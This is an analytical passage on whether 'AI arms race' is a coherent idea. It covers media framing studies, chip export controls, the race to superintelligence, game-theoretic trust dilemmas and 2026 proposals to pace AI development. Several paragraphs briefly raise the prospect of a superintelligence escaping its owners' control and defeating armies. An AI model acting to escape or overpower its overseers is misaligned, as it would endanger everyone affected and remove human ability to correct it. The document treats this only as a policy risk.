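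The study is better evidence of how governments present their aims than of what their armed forces do. Most of the strategy papers it cites date from 2017 to 2021, before the recent spending on drones, and governments don't usually publish their weapons plans. Cooperation may also be less common than it appears in the documents. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a notice from Schmid and Reuter's research group, describes a middle ground in which opportunities to cooperate across borders exist but are rarely used.

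Some scholars keep the term "arms race" but make it plural. *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, a 2025 forum in the journal *Geopolitics* by Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, connects the military uses of AI to struggles over supply chains, technological independence, alliances and where innovation happens. This drops the idea of a single race, as Asaro wanted, but it extends "arms" to contests over factories and research centres, and Asaro objected to stretching the word in this way.

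### What the news media write

Asaro says that the media use the phrase for different things, and a Georgetown University study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), comes close to testing this. The researchers searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and looked for four "frames", or ways of presenting the subject.

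| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but only 2.6 per cent of the articles about AI used any of them. Many of the others were plain financial news or similar reports. Readers who saw the AI arms race in prominent headlines could easily have overestimated how common it was.

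The count doesn't establish whether people mean different things by "arms race", because Imbrie and colleagues grouped words such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" and "rivalry" under one Competition frame when they appeared close to a mention of AI. A nuclear-style stand-off and two companies competing for engineers therefore counted as the same thing. The organisations named in these articles do suggest a mixture of commercial and international competition. AI companies made up 36 per cent of the mentions and the US government 17 per cent, while foreign governments made up little more than 1 per cent. A journalist writing about an arms race between states would presumably name the other state's government more often. But many of these articles may never have used the words "arms race", so the figures support Asaro's claim only weakly.

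The frame counts fit another of Asaro's complaints better, that observers had come to worry more about an AI arms race than about autonomous weapons. In 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was especially active, the Killer Robots frame was almost as common as the Competition frame. In 2020, Competition was more than seven times as common, with 728 occurrences to 96.

An earlier study by CSET, the same Georgetown research centre, examined some 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs and sorted their uses of the Competition frame by purpose. Most writers used the frame to explain events, but a growing share used it to call for action or to criticise the frame itself. Some of the articles in such counts may therefore be by people arguing that there is no race.

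### One supply of chips

The hardest objection to Asaro's inference is that all three kinds of competition draw on the same ingredients. In an interview for the Carnegie Council, Scharre names four main ingredients of national power in AI: data, computing hardware, skilled people, and institutions that can turn these into something useful. American controls on the export of advanced chips to China therefore affect all three kinds of competition at once. Asaro's conclusion seems to rule out a single policy of this kind.

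The objection has some historical support. After the Second World War, France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly because the same steel could make railways or guns. This one policy addressed both an economic and a military problem, and few people consider it confused. So Asaro's conclusion is too strong if it means that no single measure can help with more than one kind of AI competition.

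But the six countries agreed on what they wanted from the arrangement. With chips, a government has to decide what the controls are for, because that affects how it should use them. If the aim is to slow China's weapons, the United States might relax the controls in return for limits it could verify. If the aim is to keep American companies ahead, there is nothing to bargain over, and the chip makers' lost sales in China count as a cost of the policy. If the aim is to prevent cyberattacks, controls may slow the attackers, but somebody still has to repair the software.

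If Scharre is right that armies are years behind the laboratories, controls that set back China's best models by a year may do real damage to its software companies but very little to its army. A cheap drone that recognises a truck does not need the chips used to train the largest models.

Leicht observes in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that the US and Chinese governments are rethinking everything from export controls and military procurement to copyright under the "vague banner of race victories", which hides their lack of clear objectives. *The Great AI Game*, an Austrian policy analysis published by oiip, concludes that there are two distinct contests, which share infrastructure but have different rules, stakes and strategies.

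Export controls can produce the pattern of action and reaction that defines an arms race. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* reports that China has sped up work on its own chipmaking tools and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, and warns of a feedback loop in which each side's measures push the other to go faster. The fund is more than nine times the Pentagon's 2020 AI research budget. It will pay for factories whose chips could be used in phones, hospitals or missiles, and an American official who considers only the missiles will see it as a reason for tighter controls.

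## What did later writing on AI races add?

Asaro asked what people mean by an AI arms race. Shortly before, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had described three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. An actual race can also do harm, partly by encouraging competitors to cut corners, whether or not anyone wins. If somebody does win, the winner may have more power than anyone else can check.

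Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh sorted the dangers by how far a race has gone, whereas Asaro sorted competitions by what the rivals compete over. Contests that Asaro's division separates, such as one over medical software and one over missiles, can therefore start at the same stage, as talk.

### How talk can start a race

Suppose neither the United States nor China is rushing to build military AI. An American senator warns that China will win the race, and Congress doubles a research budget. Chinese officials can see the new budget but not the motive, so they assume the worst and raise their own. The senator can now cite Chinese spending as proof that the warning was right. This is the security dilemma again, but started by a mistaken belief instead of a weapon.

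Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of Cambridge essays whose contributors likewise think race framing is powerful more because it can make itself true than because it is accurate.

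The mechanism is plausible but hard to test, because talk of a race usually grows alongside real rivalry. China's chip fund is a poor example of it, because American export controls had cut China off from advanced chips. That gave China a reason to make its own even if no American official had ever mentioned a race.

In a 2025 essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the idea to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He argued that American companies really were racing one another, but that the race between the United States and China had begun largely as a fiction. He described the story of China's race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

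Rendall and his co-authors largely agree. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They doubt that even the American government has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to human-level AI.

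Technology companies did much to spread the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds it in their newspaper advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to write, so it isn't independent support for him.

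It is less clear whether the story is still a fiction. Governments can hide a project, so China's public silence is weak evidence that it has none. Chinese companies have been more open. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote that AI would soon match his own work on the low-level code that runs AI models, but that if he stopped, other companies would carry on and end his career anyway. He concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated by Zhang in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). Liu's arms race is between companies, so it belongs with economic competition, the first of Asaro's three uses of the term.

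### The race as an argument against regulation

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of this moratorium, which never became law, warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. Arbel and Tokson quote advertisements for it that said "we can't let China get the upper hand".

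In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this bargain, in which a country gives up safety rules in the hope of winning the race, the "Regulation Sacrifice." Asaro would object that "the race" is several different things. Abiri accepts the premise of a single race for the sake of argument and asks whether the sacrifice would deliver the lasting lead, faster innovation and better national security that its supporters promise.

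As evidence that a lead wouldn't last, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If so, a country that drops its safety rules would gain a few months' advantage but face the risks for much longer. He expects more cyberattacks and misinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

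Someone who believes there is a race could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, since a country has more reason to hurry when a rival is close behind. A few months' lead is worth little in X-ray software, but in a race to superintelligence its value depends on what the first country to build superintelligence could do in those months.

### Would superintelligence make it an arms race?

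Asaro's summary doesn't mention a race to superintelligence, which some writers think would resemble an arms race much more than ordinary AI competition does. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine". It holds that once AI can do most of the work of AI research, the leading country's AI will improve itself faster than its rivals can improve theirs. The leader would then use it to invent weapons and defences, such as a working missile shield, and could disarm everyone else with little loss to itself.

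An invented example shows why a short lead could matter so much. Suppose a single number measures how capable an AI is, and two countries are six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. The *Dreadnought* gave Germany a chance to catch up in 1906, but here the leader would pull further ahead, and one side's gain would be the other's loss.

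In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for such a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability must be very sudden, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. Superintelligence must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities isn't at its enemy's mercy.

Arbel and Tokson doubt both conditions. AI knowledge leaks. For example, DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI had shown that such models worked. Many of China's nuclear systems also aren't on a network that an AI could hack. In May 2026 Arbel and Tokson also questioned whether AI that improves AI would produce runaway growth. Later evidence has weakened part of that doubt. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the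 Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. But he says this is happening across the industry, and if several companies speed up together, none of them necessarily gets further ahead.

The nuclear condition is harder to judge. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks whether human-level AI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons within reach of more people. In the second case, there would be no single winner.

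### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage has good reason not to race. They don't try to settle whether that belief is correct.

If Chinese leaders thought an American project was about to put them at the United States' mercy, they might attack its data centres before it was finished. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but one using so much electricity, equipment and staff would be hard to hide. If secrecy fails, Chinese spies can steal the results and eliminate the American lead. China has more reason to attack if it knows about the project but its spies can't steal the results.

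The risk of losing control also rises. An AI that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat its owner's army, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to make the AI safe. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people who commanded the AI would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which might end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

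A state might still race because it expects its rival to. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these numbers, with state A's result first and B's second.

| What the states do | Result |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 |
| Only A races | 2, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 |

A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. But in the earlier comparison of Asaro's uses, A did better by putting AI in weapons whatever B did.

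If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then holding back gives A an average of 10p, and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than one ninth, so with these numbers even a suspicious state should hold back. But if racing alone gave A 9 instead of 2, A would need to think B more likely than not to hold back. If it gave A more than 10, A would race however much it trusted B.

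These calculations also show how talk of a race could lead both sides into one that neither wanted. Each time a speaker says that China is racing, the American estimate of p falls, and a Chinese official who hears the speech may lower China's estimate too.

Katzke and Futerman want to use inspections to raise p. They think inspections would work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That assumption looks weaker now. If companies use the AI they sell to build its successor, an inspector may find it hard to tell commercial work from work on superintelligence.

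Rendall and colleagues weigh three risks of a race: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from past arms races, but the comparison fits the third less well. In an ordinary arms race, each side would be glad if its rival's weapons failed, but if China lost control of a superintelligence, Americans might die too. Rendall and colleagues therefore want states to share what they learn about AI safety, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

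Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control was a reason to race, because only a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would let the United States get that far ahead, and that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety. Their second objection seems stronger, because a government that has given up safety rules in order to win may not want to restore them once it is ahead.

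How much risk a government accepts also depends on how bad it considers each possible disaster. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction will go ahead. But if China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, holding back is better for any government that considers extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance, and most people would presumably put the ratio far higher.

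### Ferguson's case for the race

Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary director, argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that good intentions won't overcome the logic of competition in military AI. He draws mainly on the war in Ukraine, where drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. A weapon without a crew can be smaller, faster and cheaper, and its owner can accept losing it. No human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of such weapons a day, or react in time to an attack by 10,000 of them, so armies will need AI for both. An American plan from December 2025 aimed to raise production to 300,000 drones by 2027, about a twentieth of what Ukraine was making.

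This is a strong argument that armies will want AI in their weapons, the third of Asaro's uses, and it rests on events in an actual war. Ferguson covers superintelligence in only one short passage, where he predicts that neither the United States nor China will accept limits on it, particularly while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies also pursue it. His evidence about drones doesn't establish this. Ukraine shows that cheap machines beat expensive ones, but a country can act on that lesson without trying to build superintelligence.

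Ferguson's broader objection is that verification would be difficult, because software is easy to hide or falsify and states that spy on each other's AI would be foolish to let foreign inspectors near their own. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they have in mind a huge project, with data centres and power lines that a satellite can see. Both could be right about their own case, since an inspector can count the chips in a data centre but can't tell from a drone's casing what its software will do. Ferguson's worry may eventually apply to both cases, because Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people one day build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

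Ferguson discloses investments in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, which could gain from a military build-up. This conflict of interest is a reason to check his figures, though his argument about verification doesn't depend on the figures.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. The race they had in mind was towards AI that builds better AI. By asking for an international effort, they treated it as something countries could slow together, unlike the race framing, in which one country has to win.

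Amodei took up the phrase in a September essay. He proposes that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He uses "race" for competition between companies, saying that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" and that he would like a "race to the top" on safety. But he also addresses competition between countries, saying that pacing needn't sacrifice the United States' lead in AI.

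The two contests call for different treatment of China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. In his plan these restrictions are meant for safety, because American companies can risk slowing down only if China doesn't overtake them. A Chinese official would see the same restrictions if America were racing to win, so it is not surprising that Beijing read them as an attempt to win.

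In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which abilities a "lead in AI" refers to, how large the lead is and how long it would last. He agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he doesn't think anyone has shown that a slightly better model brings military domination, since factories, energy and alliances matter too. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, the United States might not be able to control it either.

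*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) discusses legislation for the leading AI companies. Amodei's suggestions include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opens by describing "a world with a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, a more crowded race than one between two countries. An American law, however, would mainly slow the American actors.

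China still matters to this plan because the waits could use up the American lead. Scharre put that lead at six to twelve months in 2025. If that estimate still held and Chinese companies kept up their pace, roughly two to four waits of 90 days would eliminate the lead. It would last longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, as Arbel and Tokson's examples suggest, because American delays would then slow them down too.

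David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes regulators who end up serving the companies they supervise, for example through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. His charge is about a commercial race and doesn't depend on whether China has AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a similar worry about the September essay from the opposite political direction. Karpf favours regulation but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race for customers and investors.

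Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks had told the two companies in September to slow down if they wished and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted companies to be liable for the harm their products cause, and opposed requiring government approval for new models. The advice to slow down is reasonable in an ordinary market, where other companies can serve the customers. It fits badly with Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", unless Sacks expected other American companies to keep the country ahead while the two leaders slowed down.
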